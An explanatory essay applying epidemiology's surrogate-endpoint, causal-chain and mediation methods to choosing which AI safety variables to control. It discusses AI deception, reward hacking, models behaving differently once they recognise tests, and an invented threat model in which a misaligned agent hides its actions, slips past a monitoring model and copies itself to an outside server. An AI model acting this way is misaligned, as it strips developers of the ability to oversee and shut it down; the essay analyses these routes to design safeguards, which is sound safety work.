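# Choosing intermediate variables to control in causal chains from AI behaviour to harm

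## Intermediate variables and why AI safety relies on them

An intermediate variable is anything measurable that lies between the design or behaviour of an AI system and the harm that finally matters. That final harm, the outcome, may be deaths, large financial losses or a loss of human control over AI systems. People who work on AI safety seldom get to observe severe outcomes, so they measure and try to change things that come earlier: whether a model deceives its users, how good it is at dangerous tasks, whether several systems make the same mistakes. Controlling such a variable helps only if the harm falls along with it. Epidemiology, which studies the causes of disease and death in populations, has worked on that condition for decades. The serious debate began in the late 1980s, partly because trials of AIDS drugs needed biological measures that researchers could trust, as Lassere, Johnson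 and colleagues (2012) recount in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*

### Why the outcome is seldom the thing measured

Strokes are more common than AI catastrophes, but testing whether a treatment prevents them is still expensive because it takes many patients and several years. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials of blood pressure treatment. The trials followed 344,716 people for a median of just over four years, and 13,772 of them, about 4%, had a stroke. Researchers can measure blood pressure instead. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a glossary entry by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, gives the usual reasons for this kind of substitution: effects on the earlier variable can be detected sooner and with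 far fewer patients. There is also an ethical reason, since doctors cannot give patients a placebo merely to see how many fall ill when a good treatment already exists.

Severe AI harm is even harder to measure. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI safety with car safety. Engineers can crash test cars, and a fault they miss typically leads to a handful of accidents, a recall and a fix. Nobody can run an equivalent test on an AI system that has a real opportunity to take control of the world. A system might behave well in every test but differently once the opportunity is real, when a recall may be impossible.

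A harm that reached a whole society would also leave no comparison group. Medicine has a similar problem because nobody ever observes the same patient both with and without a treatment, a difficulty that *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) treats as fundamental. Medical trials get around much of it by comparing large groups of patients, but there would be no second society to compare with the harmed one.

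### Blood pressure and stroke

Most patients care about their blood pressure because it affects their risk of stroke, so stroke is the outcome and blood pressure is an intermediate variable.

People with high blood pressure have more strokes. This correlation is enough to make blood pressure a *marker*, a variable that is correlated with an outcome but may not cause it. Age, for instance, raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke, so the two would be correlated even if high blood pressure did not cause strokes. A common cause like age is called a *confounder*.

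A *lever* is a variable that someone changes in order to change the outcome, so a correlation with the outcome is not enough. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* points out that high risk among people with high blood pressure does not establish that lowering the pressure lowers the risk. Randomised trials can establish this because chance decides who gets the drug. In the trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, each reduction of 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in systolic pressure, the upper of the two readings, cut the risk of stroke by 13% and of death from cardiovascular disease by 5%. Larger reductions in pressure brought proportionally larger benefits. One would expect this pattern if blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause (here the drug) produces part of its effect on the outcome.

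Blood pressure also serves as a *surrogate*, a variable that researchers measure in place of the outcome to judge whether an intervention works. The official American definition, reproduced in ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint*, contrasts it with a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". A doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure is using it as a lever, whereas a regulator who approves a new pill because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes, is using it as a surrogate. Not every intermediate variable is a surrogate, and the two terms are not synonyms, according to the *surrogate endpoint* entry in HTA Glossary, a reference work on health technology assessment.

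A surrogate is specific to an outcome, a class of intervention and a population, and *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* asks anyone who proposes one to name all three. Blood pressure shows why, even though many in the field regard it as the nearest thing to a gold standard. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists it as a validated surrogate for stroke, heart attack and death. Lassere and colleagues examined 18 placebo or no-treatment trials and found good support for stroke, but from the same trials they could not estimate any fall in blood pressure that would reliably predict fewer deaths.

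Finally, a *trigger* is a variable whose level sets off safeguards. According to the American Heart Association's summary *Top Things to Know*, the 2025 American guideline recommends drugs for all adults with an average blood pressure of 140/90 or more. The threshold is 130/80 for people who have had a stroke, who have diabetes or certain other diseases, or whose predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 7.5%. Blood pressure is both a trigger and a lever here, because crossing the threshold starts treatment that lowers the pressure. A previous stroke is only a trigger, because no drug can undo it, but it is still a sensible reason to treat someone earlier. A trigger has to identify the cases where safeguards are worth having, but unlike a lever, it doesn't have to be a cause of the harm.

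### A good marker can be a useless lever

C-reactive protein, which the liver releases into the blood during inflammation, predicts stroke fairly well. Gorey, McCabe and Kelly (2023), in *Inflammation*, describe an analysis of 160,309 people with no earlier cardiovascular disease. A threefold higher level of the protein was associated with a 27% higher risk of ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, after adjustment for the established risk factors.

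A drug that lowers the protein would prevent strokes only if the protein helps cause them. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, which discusses the protein's similar association with heart disease, gives two other explanations for such a pattern. A confounder may drive both, or early, undiagnosed disease may raise the protein. Genes offer a way to check, because some people inherit variants that raise their C-reactive protein for life, largely independently of how they live. If the protein caused heart disease, these people should have more of it. They do not, according to *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which cites a pooled risk ratio of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). This result concerns heart disease and not stroke, though the review concludes that the protein is unlikely to cause vascular disease in general.

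Results from a large trial of ziltivekimab came out in July 2026. The drug blocks interleukin-6, a signalling molecule that stimulates the liver to make C-reactive protein. Ten days before the results, the American College of Cardiology had cautioned in *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026) that "A biomarker effect does not guarantee event reduction." The trial enrolled 6,385 patients with arterial disease, kidney disease and raised C-reactive protein, and counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes together, according to Beaney's *Novo Nordisk's mAb for MACE risk reduction fails in Phase III trial* (2026). The drug lowered the protein as expected but did not lower the number of events. Novo Nordisk (2026), the drug's maker, gave a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11), where 1 means no difference from placebo.

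Inflammation may still be harmful despite this result. Gorey and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which canakinumab, a drug that acts one step further up the same pathway, did reduce cardiovascular events. They also cite genetic evidence that had suggested interleukin-6 itself causes stroke, so people disappointed by the 2026 result had based their hopes on more than a correlation. But lowering C-reactive protein is not enough to show that a drug prevents heart attacks and strokes. Doctors can still use the protein to decide whom to treat, and American guidelines suggest cholesterol-lowering statins for people at intermediate risk whose level is high.

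### How to read an arrow diagram

Epidemiologists draw these relationships as arrows.

```
                           confounder
                           /        \
                         v            v
intervention ---> intermediate ---> outcome
     |              variable           ^
     |                                 |
     +--------- direct effect ---------+
```

An arrow means that a change in the variable at its tail produces a change in the variable at its head. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that no such influence exists. In the stroke example, the intervention is a drug, the intermediate variable is blood pressure, the outcome is stroke and the confounder is age.

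The drug can affect the outcome by two routes. One runs through blood pressure. The other, along the bottom, is the direct effect, which includes every effect, good or bad, that the drug has on stroke risk without going through blood pressure. A direct effect can outweigh the indirect one, as with some heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats but raised mortality. No arrow points to the intervention, because in a randomised trial chance alone determines who receives it. In ordinary practice, doctors choose whom to treat, often taking age into account, so the diagram would need another arrow from the confounder to the intervention.

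Suppose someone erases the arrow from the intermediate variable to the outcome. The two still rise and fall together because the confounder affects both. The variable is still a good marker, but changing it no longer changes the outcome. C-reactive protein is roughly in this position. No amount of data on the intermediate variable and the outcome alone can show which diagram is right. The same could happen with AI. General ability might increase both how often a model deceives its testers and how much damage it can do, and the two would then be correlated whether or not deception caused the damage.

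### Deception, capability thresholds and correlated errors

Three AI variables recur below. The medical terms apply to them by analogy, because most work applying surrogate methods to AI has studied other things.

Deception means that an AI system creates false beliefs in its users, developers or monitors. It is an obvious variable to control, but it is hard to measure. Karnofsky notes that a drop in observed deception after training can mean either that the system has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers dispute how sound the existing tests are. *Stated values, revealed habits* states that a model's score stops predicting its behaviour in use once the model can recognise a test.

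A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or limits apply. For example, a developer might restrict access to a model once it can give a novice substantial help towards building a biological weapon. Reaching the threshold triggers the restriction, which leaves the model's ability unchanged.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several AI systems, or a system and its checker, tend to make on the same cases. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten, they both miss one fault in a hundred when their misses are independent, and one in ten when their misses always coincide.

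### Who has applied these methods to AI

AI researchers have their own concerns about proxy measures, centred on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Developers cannot write down exactly what they want from a model, so they train it on a proxy reward built from human ratings or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually leads to reward hacking: early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but later the model finds worse outputs that still score well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of Goodhart's law from earlier work, one of them explicitly causal. This research is strong on how optimisation affects a proxy, but deals less with the epidemiologist's question of whether a given intervention changes the outcome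 by changing the proxy.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addressed that question with a conceptual argument. The speaker argued that a correlation between metric and target doesn't establish whether improving the metric will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure grows. The speaker used as a model the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a metric is useful only while each gain in the metric is matched by a gain in the target, so analysts should study how well the gains match.

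The most direct transfer from medicine comes from Spotify, the music company. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a team may release a change to a product built on a language model based on test scores alone, without first trying it on users. He adopts the clinical standard that effects on the surrogate, here the test scores, must predict effects on the outcome across many interventions. His outcomes are engagement, revenue and the share of support requests resolved. A company can observe these for hundreds of past changes, but nobody can do the same for catastrophes.

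*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with harm. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and finds that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity. It describes "proxy chains", in which people treat a measure such as a refusal rate as if it were a real-world result, and notes that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. As a partial remedy, it estimates exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, has similar refusal rates for self-harm (97.8%) and for hate and toxicity (95.1%), but the estimated exposures are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries respectively. The exposure figure for violence and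 extremism must be an error, because it is larger than the prevalence used to calculate it. Exposure still does not measure injury, and the review draws on safety engineering and measurement theory, not on the study of surrogates.

In *AI Epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025), who works at a compliance company, borrows more openly from public health. He proposes scoring AI outputs for risk, accuracy and alignment with institutional guidelines, then using the scores to predict failures, much as doctors use cholesterol and blood pressure to predict heart attacks. The scores are therefore markers, and a statistical association with failure would not show that improving a score prevents it. Some of the failures he counts are also just cases where an expert overrode the AI. The Surrogate Science Project lists several AI practices as surrogacy problems, including using language models as judges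 and treating a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation, but its featured projects concern biomarkers and drug development. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), which examines what a process score adds once the end result and the cost are known, cites the medical literature on misleading surrogates.

Medical researchers have begun to use AI predictions as surrogate outcomes in trials. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that a model can be good at predicting who will fall ill without being a good surrogate for a treatment's effect.

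The AI literature on intermediate variables consists of a few papers, a talk and a project page, mostly from December 2025 or later. None of these sources tests whether changing an intermediate variable made harm less severe. According to an April 2026 conference report from Stanford Data Science, one speaker called the leading AI companies a rich and "mostly untouched playground" for causal inference researchers.

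## Drawing the chain and deciding how close to the harm to act

Most harms can come about in several ways. A safety team that considers only one may choose an intervention that blocks it and leaves the others open, so it makes sense to map the routes to a harm before choosing where to act. Epidemiologists have a simple model for mapping these routes, but they have debated how far back along a route to act since at least the 1980s.

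### Component causes

People say that flipping a switch turns on a light, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. Rothman and Greenland (2005) use this example in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* to introduce sufficient and component causes. A *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, none of them superfluous. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*.

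In their medical example, a head injury leaves someone with poor balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may all have contributed. A handrail could have prevented the fracture, even though most people who walk on paths without handrails never break a hip, and many hips break elsewhere. Blocking one component prevents every case that depends on it, even if some of the other components are unknown. This is encouraging for AI safety, because nobody fully understands the mechanism of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

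The same disease usually has more than one sufficient cause. In a younger woman, the set that leads to a heart attack may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have a heart attack without either, as the educational note *types of causes* points out. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* gives an abstract example with five sets. E is the factor under study and each U is some other factor:

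1. E and U1
2. U2 and U3
3. U1 and U4
4. U5 alone
5. U6, without E

Removing E prevents the first set from occurring, but it doesn't help a person who also has U2 and U3. Removing U1 would do more, because it prevents two sets. For a person who has U6, removing E causes the disease. Something similar could happen with AI. A model that often makes small mistakes keeps its users alert. If developers eliminate these mistakes, users may stop checking and miss a rare serious one.

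The ideal variable to control is one that belongs to every set of causes that together produce the harm. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to give someone cholera, but *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that it is a necessary factor if every mechanism leading to cholera includes it. If so, clean water would prevent every case.

It is tempting to rank levers by the share of the harm that each one accounts for, but these shares overlap. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years:

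| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Without smoking, people who smoke and drink would have had a rate of 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without alcohol they would have had a rate of 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both. Scientists who disputed a 1970s estimate that as much as 40% of cancer came from exposures at work wrongly assumed that such shares can't exceed 100% in total. They added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol, and concluded that too little was left over for work. An investigator could likewise attribute 70% of a company's AI incidents to deception and 60% to weak monitoring without contradiction.

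The strength of a cause also depends on the prevalence of the factors it interacts with. In the table, smoking adds 3 cases among people who don't drink and 9 among those who do. Deception by AI systems would do little damage where people independently check everything that matters, and more as they check less. An estimate of how much harm a lever would prevent can therefore go out of date even if the AI system stays the same.

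### Two chains drawn backwards

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the route from AI to harm into five stages: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, use, initial harm and impact. They advise choosing a specific use, harm or impact first and then working out the other stages. They acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of steps, and that there are various equally valid ways to map them onto the stages.

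An analyst working backwards starts by naming the harm narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "AI-enabled cybercrime" is too vague. The analyst then lists the conditions that all had to hold immediately before the harm, and asks how the harm could still have happened with one of them missing, since each answer is another path. The analyst repeats this for the earlier conditions until the list reaches things that somebody could change.

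Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who breaks into an arms manufacturer's computers using spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The criminal sells the stolen files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon. Bernardi and colleagues also mention insiders as a route to the same files, so the chain has at least two paths. In a drawing of the chain, a plus sign marks a condition that must also hold.

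```
PHISHING PATH                            INSIDER PATH
AI model can write the emails            employee is willing to steal
 + criminal has staff contact details             |
 + an employee believes an email                  |
           |                                      |
           +-----> thief has an account <---------+
                          |
                          |  + account can open the secret files
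                          v
                  thief has the files
                          |
                          |  + a foreign state buys them
                          |  + its engineers know how to use them
                          v
              state copies the weapon; deaths
```

Training the model to refuse to write such emails blocks the phishing path at best, and only for criminals who can't write good emails themselves or find another model. Letting only a few employees open the files, and only with a colleague's approval, works against both paths. Planting false documents among the real ones also works against both, and it helps even after the theft.

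The second chain has to be different because there may be no criminal in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already separates the two cases, with one set of threat models for kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, and another for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues also include a loss-of-control case, but it concerns institutions that gradually hand their decisions to AI. The example here is invented and involves a misaligned agent, meaning an AI system that acts on goals its developer did not intend. The harm is that the agent copies itself to an outside server, where the developer can't turn it off.

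```
CONCEALED PATH                           OPEN PATH
agent has an unintended goal             agent has an unintended goal
 + is able to copy itself                 + is able to copy itself
 + hides what it is doing                 + acts before anyone reads the logs
 + monitoring model misses the signs              |
           |                                      |
           +-----> nobody stops the attempt <-----+
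                          |
                          |  + agent can reach an outside server
                          v
               copy runs outside the company
                          |
                          |  + nobody finds it in time
                          v
                   loss of control
```

Deception appears only in the concealed path, so a perfectly honest agent could still escape by the open one. Correlated errors also matter mainly in the concealed path, where a monitoring model may have the same blind spots as the agent. Both paths require the agent to be able to copy itself and to access an outside server. The ability to copy itself is therefore a reasonable trigger for extra safeguards. Cutting off access to outside servers looks like the best place in the diagram to intervene, but agents need the internet for much of their useful work.

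The diagram is also incomplete. Somebody could steal the model, or an employee could instruct it to copy itself, and the agent wouldn't need an unintended goal in either case. A chain is a hypothesis about how harm happens. Rothman and Greenland say that most components of a sufficient cause are unknown for biological effects, and we probably know even less about the causes of a kind of AI harm that has never occurred.

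### The dispute over near and far causes

In epidemiology, proximal causes are close to the disease in the causal chain, and distal causes are far from it. High cholesterol is a proximal cause of heart disease, and low income is a distal one. Several epidemiologists have complained that their field pays too much attention to proximal causes, though they give different reasons.

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in 1985 that the causes of individual cases may differ from the causes of a population's overall rate of disease. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot illustrates the difference with villages that lack clean water. In such a village, children may be healthier if their families boil the water, so a study of individuals might lead to advice about boiling it. A comparison with villages that have clean water might instead lead engineers to build a better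 supply.

A study of individuals cannot detect a cause that affects everyone equally. If everybody had smoked the same amount, smoking would explain none of the differences in who got lung cancer. Even where people's habits vary, individual differences can be misleading. Marmot reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Similarly, if every leading developer trains models in much the same way, comparing their models will not reveal a danger that comes from the training method.

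Rose then contrasted two strategies of prevention. The high-risk strategy is to find and protect the people in most danger, and the population strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little. He used figures on Down's syndrome to show the limits of the high-risk strategy. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of the cases, compared with only 13% for mothers aged 40 and over. Rose also calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 mmHg would correspond to a fall of about 30% in deaths attributable to blood pressure. He did not reject the high-risk strategy, which gives people a personal reason to act and concentrates limited resources where the need is greatest. A population strategy does little for each person who takes part, and Rose admitted that this makes it hard to motivate patients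 and doctors.

Capability thresholds resemble the high-risk strategy, because they reserve the strictest safeguards for the most capable systems. They make sense if most of the harm would come from a few very capable models, but they would miss most of it if it came from millions of ordinary models, each with a small chance of causing an accident.

Tony McMichael made a broader criticism in a 1998 lecture called "Prisoners of the Proximate". Epi Monitor's *SER Keynoter Challenges Epidemiologists to Seek a Fuller Understanding of Disease Causation* (1998) lists the four constraints he saw on the field: a focus on near risk factors, a preoccupation with individuals, a static view of how people acquire risks, and a reluctance to study the future. He complained that epidemiologists often treated populations as "mere aggregates of free-range individuals". He asked them to look upstream more often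 and to help society foresee the health effects of rapid change. The last request fits AI particularly well, because waiting for enough cases to study is a poor plan when one case could be catastrophic. A commentary, *Continuing to Loosen the Constraints on Epidemiology in an Age of Change* (2017), praises McMichael's paper and says the field has since addressed some of the constraints.

Link and Phelan (1995) make the argument that bears most directly on choosing which variable to control, in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*. They wanted health researchers to ask what puts people "at risk of risks". Money, knowledge, power, prestige and helpful social connections are useful against almost any disease, because people can apply them to whatever danger they face. For example, people with these resources are well placed to get a new screening test first. Link and Phelan therefore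 call social conditions a *fundamental cause*. According to Phelan and Link (2015), addressing the mechanisms that link social conditions to disease cannot eradicate the resulting health inequalities, because new mechanisms reliably replace the old ones.

This is a claim about inequality. A vaccine could save many lives among rich and poor alike while the gap between them persisted, so the theory does not predict that blocked deaths will return. The comparison with AI is looser still, but replacement may be more of a problem there in one respect. Nobody in Link and Phelan's account is trying to make poor people ill, whereas a criminal whose phishing emails stop working has good reason to look for another method. Training can have a similar effect without any intention, because it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. General ability is also a flexible resource that a model can apply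 to many routes. Developers can respond to restrictions in this way too, for instance by switching to other training methods when a rule limits one measure of training. Honest errors are different, because nothing drives a search for new ones. A safety team should therefore expect more replacement when it blocks misuse or rewarded concealment than when it fixes an ordinary bug.

In a 2008 article, Nancy Krieger proposed dropping the terms "proximal" and "distal" because they confuse distance in space, distance in time and causal strength. Her example, quoted in Frakt's *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, is a cigarette, which carries carcinogens into the lungs and is also a profitable product that companies market and governments tax. The social and biological levels exist together, so Krieger thinks it is wrong to place one before the other. She also warns that people who keep searching upstream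 may overlook who gains and who loses from a policy. Frakt adds that causes can run in both directions, since income affects where people live, which in turn affects their income.

Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, agree with much of this but want to keep the terms "proximal" and "distal" and use them more carefully. They point out that "levels", one of Krieger's preferred terms ("levels, pathways, and power"), is at least as ambiguous as "proximal". They also show that a social cause can occupy different positions relative to biological causes. Lack of clean water is distal when it exposes people to infection. Diet and genes can affect stomach cancer in parallel, with neither working through the other. In studies of education, genes that parents do not pass on can still affect a child's attainment through the home the parents create, so the social factor is proximal.

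These positions determine what an intervention can do. If genes affect education only through the home, changing the home can override the genes. If two causes work in parallel, fixing one leaves the other's effect in place. Concealed faults and honest errors in AI systems are roughly parallel, so training a model to be honest would not by itself make it competent. A factor that comes earlier in time is not necessarily further up the path. A weakness in a company's monitoring, for example, may be years older than the model without having caused anything the model does.

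### The case for near levers

Rothman and two colleagues defended the traditional focus in a 1998 article about whether epidemiologists should try to eradicate poverty. According to Ross and Kendler, Rothman's group argued that further upstream, inferences become "less secure" and interventions become less efficient and less effective.

Suppose each step in a causal chain passes on 70% of any change to the next step. An intervention one step from the harm then keeps 70% of its effect, while one four steps away keeps only 24%. Other influences also enter at each step, so it takes more data to detect the remaining effect. Real chains are less regular, but anyone who proposes intervening further from the harm has to defend more assumptions.

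Near levers also give faster feedback. A company that installs a new monitor can plant known faults and learn within days how many the monitor catches. If a government changes the incentives that lead companies to deploy unsafe systems, it may wait years to see any effect. But the faster feedback covers only the intermediate variable, here the share of planted faults caught, and severe harm may not fall as that share rises. A single company can also often use a near lever without anyone else's agreement.

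Ross and Kendler argue that causes near the harm are not always better targets than distant ones. They say that restricting the marketing and availability of alcohol reduces alcoholism more than individual treatment does. Similarly, helping people to stop smoking takes fewer interventions than dealing separately with each carcinogen and each kind of damage to cells. A distant cause is an attractive target when it branches into many near ones, and a near cause is attractive when many paths converge on it. However, if an intervention at the last step before a severe AI harm fails, there is no time for a second attempt.

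### Where AI writers propose to act

Bernardi and colleagues argue for doing more at the later stages of their chain. They call measures that affect which capabilities exist and who can use them *capability-modifying*. Three kinds of *adaptation* measures reduce the damage from a given level of capability and diffusion.

| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Phishing | Gradual loss of control |
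|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Limit automated decisions in high-stakes fields |
| Defence | Initial harm, once the use occurs | Train staff to recognise phishing | Require human oversight of certain decisions |
| Remedy | Impact, once the initial harm occurs | Plant false documents on the server | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

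Their main argument is that the early stages are becoming harder to control. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, regulators would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers. Some developers release models without safeguards, and anyone with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards cheaply. Early restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, limiting a model's virology information makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

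Bernardi and colleagues want more attention to stages near the harm. This conflicts less with McMichael's advice than it might seem to, because most of their proposals are for whole societies, such as laws, backup power for hospitals and agreements between countries. A measure can be close to the harm in the causal chain and still be broad in scope, which supports Krieger's complaint that people use one scale for several different things. Punishment is also awkward to place in the chain. It comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues classify it as avoidance because the threat of punishment deters people beforehand.

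Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptation takes time. Serious measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood, and AI is developing quickly, so some damage may become irreversible before institutions respond. Remedies are therefore weakest against the worst outcomes. If a misaligned system took control of a society, there might be nobody left with the power to apply a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues offer their framework as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about how well any particular measure would work, so it helps generate candidate measures but does not rank them.

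Their loss-of-control case is an example of what AI governance researchers call *structural risk*, danger that comes from incentives and institutions and can arise without a malicious user or a faulty system. A company lets AI make more of its decisions because AI seems cheaper or better. The decisions become harder for people to check, so the company brings in AI auditors and depends on AI even more.

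If competition drives this process, it could act as a fundamental cause. A ban on AI board members might lead companies to keep human directors who approve whatever the AI recommends. Changing the incentives would mean acting further from the harm, and might close both routes. But it is unclear how strong the competitive pressure is. Governments already impose strict rules on medicine and finance despite competition, and they might do the same for AI if the harm were obvious, though a slow loss of oversight might never become obvious enough.

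### One hundred incidents

Suppose a group of companies has 100 AI incidents a year, of which 60 come from faults that the AI systems concealed, 25 from honest errors and 15 from misuse. The near lever is a detector that stops 80% of the incidents from concealed faults but no others, so it prevents 48. The far lever is a change in how companies build and deploy their systems. It cuts all three kinds of incident by 40%, so it prevents 40.

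The near lever's advantage depends on how many of the blocked incidents return by another path. The detector leaves the underlying faults in place, and they may cause trouble in ways it does not cover. If half of the blocked incidents return, the near lever prevents only 24. If more than one in six return, the far lever prevents more, provided that its own effect lasts.

This last condition applies to distal levers too, because criminals can adapt to new deployment rules as well as to detectors. People who favour distal levers often assume that nothing will replace what they remove. If half of the concealed faults and half of the misuse return whichever lever the companies use, but honest errors do not, the far lever prevents 12, 10 and 3 incidents, or 25 in total.

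| What returns | Near lever prevents | Far lever prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 40 |
| Half of what the near lever blocks | 24 | 40 |
| Half of all blocked concealed faults and misuse | 24 | 25 |

Delay can reduce a lever's effect as much as replacement does. If the far lever takes two years to set up, it prevents 120 incidents over five years, assuming none return. The near lever also prevents 120 if it starts at once and half of the incidents it blocks return.

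Counting incidents also treats them all as equally bad. If each case of misuse did ten times as much damage as any other incident, the far lever would prevent almost twice as much damage as the near lever (94 units against 48), even with nothing returning. A safety team that knew only the number of incidents would wrongly choose the near lever.

The companies could also use both levers. The far lever would leave 36 incidents from concealed faults, and the detector would stop about 29 of those if it remained equally effective. If nothing returned, the two levers together would prevent about 69 incidents. Adding their separate totals would give 88, which is too high because it double-counts the incidents that either lever alone would have stopped.

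## Estimating how much harm a change in one variable would remove

The example of the 100 incidents gave the effect of each lever, but a real safety team has to estimate it. Epidemiologists estimate such effects with *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that acts through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. There is more than one way to divide the effect, and the results can differ so much that a team using the wrong one could discard its best lever.

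### Four effects in one example

Suppose a company can train its models in a risky way, for instance by rewarding results that nobody checks. The models then report on their own work, and 50% of the reports are deceptive after risky training, compared with 40% without it. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of harm depends on both the training and whether the report is deceptive.

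| | Honest report | Deceptive report |
|---|---|---|
| Risky training | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| No risky training | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Deception adds 0.10 to the chance of harm after risky training but only 0.02 without it, perhaps because models that had risky training have worse faults to hide. Statisticians call this difference in effect an *interaction*.

Mediation analysis relies on *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to the same case under conditions that may never have occurred. Y(1) stands for the harm that would follow risky training, and Y(0) for the harm without it. M(1) and M(0) stand for whether the report would be deceptive under each kind of training. Y(1, 0) is the harm that would follow if someone imposed risky training and also made the report honest. Analysts compare averages over many cases, written E[ ]. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, sets out the standard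 definitions:

| Effect | Definition | Here | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | 0.070 − 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Controlled direct effect without deception | E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)] | 0.02 − 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 0.060 − 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | 0.070 − 0.060 | 0.010 |

After risky training, half the reports carry a risk of 0.12 and half a risk of 0.02, which averages 0.070. The same calculation without risky training gives 0.018. The 0.060 is what the average risk would be if the company used risky training but each report stayed as it would have been without it. In that case, 40% of the reports would be deceptive, so the average would be 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.02.

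The controlled direct effect is the effect that would remain if deception were fixed at the same value in every case. It depends on the value chosen, and is 0.010 if every report is honest and 0.090 if every report is deceptive. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but there is generally no indirect effect that can be added to the controlled direct effect to give the total.

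In practice, analysts often estimate the effects from two regression equations, where A is the training:

```
E[Y] = θ0 + θ1·A + θ2·M + θ3·A·M
E[M] = β0 + β1·A

controlled direct effect at M = m:   θ1 + θ3·m
natural direct effect:               θ1 + θ3·β0
natural indirect effect:             β1·(θ2 + θ3)
```

In the example, θ1 is 0.01, θ2 is 0.02, θ3 is 0.08, β0 is 0.4 and β1 is 0.1. With these values, the formulas give the sizes in the table. The older "product method" leaves out the interaction term, θ3, and takes β1·θ2 as the indirect effect.

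### The share carried and the share removed

The *proportion mediated* is the share of the total effect that operates through deception. It equals the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is 0.010 / 0.052, or 19%. The *proportion eliminated* is the share that would be removed if the company held deception at zero. It equals the difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect, divided by the total effect, which is 0.042 / 0.052, or 81%.

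Eliminating deception would remove 81% of the effect of risky training. A company that saw only the 19% might wrongly decide that deception was a minor problem.

VanderWeele (2014) explains the gap by splitting a total effect into four parts.

| Part of the total effect | Size | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction | 0.010 | Risky training does some harm even when reports are honest |
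| Interaction only | 0.032 | Risky training makes the usual 40% of deceptive reports more dangerous |
| Both | 0.008 | The additional 10% of deceptive reports are more dangerous too |
| Mediation only | 0.002 | The additional 10% would do some harm even at the usual level of danger |

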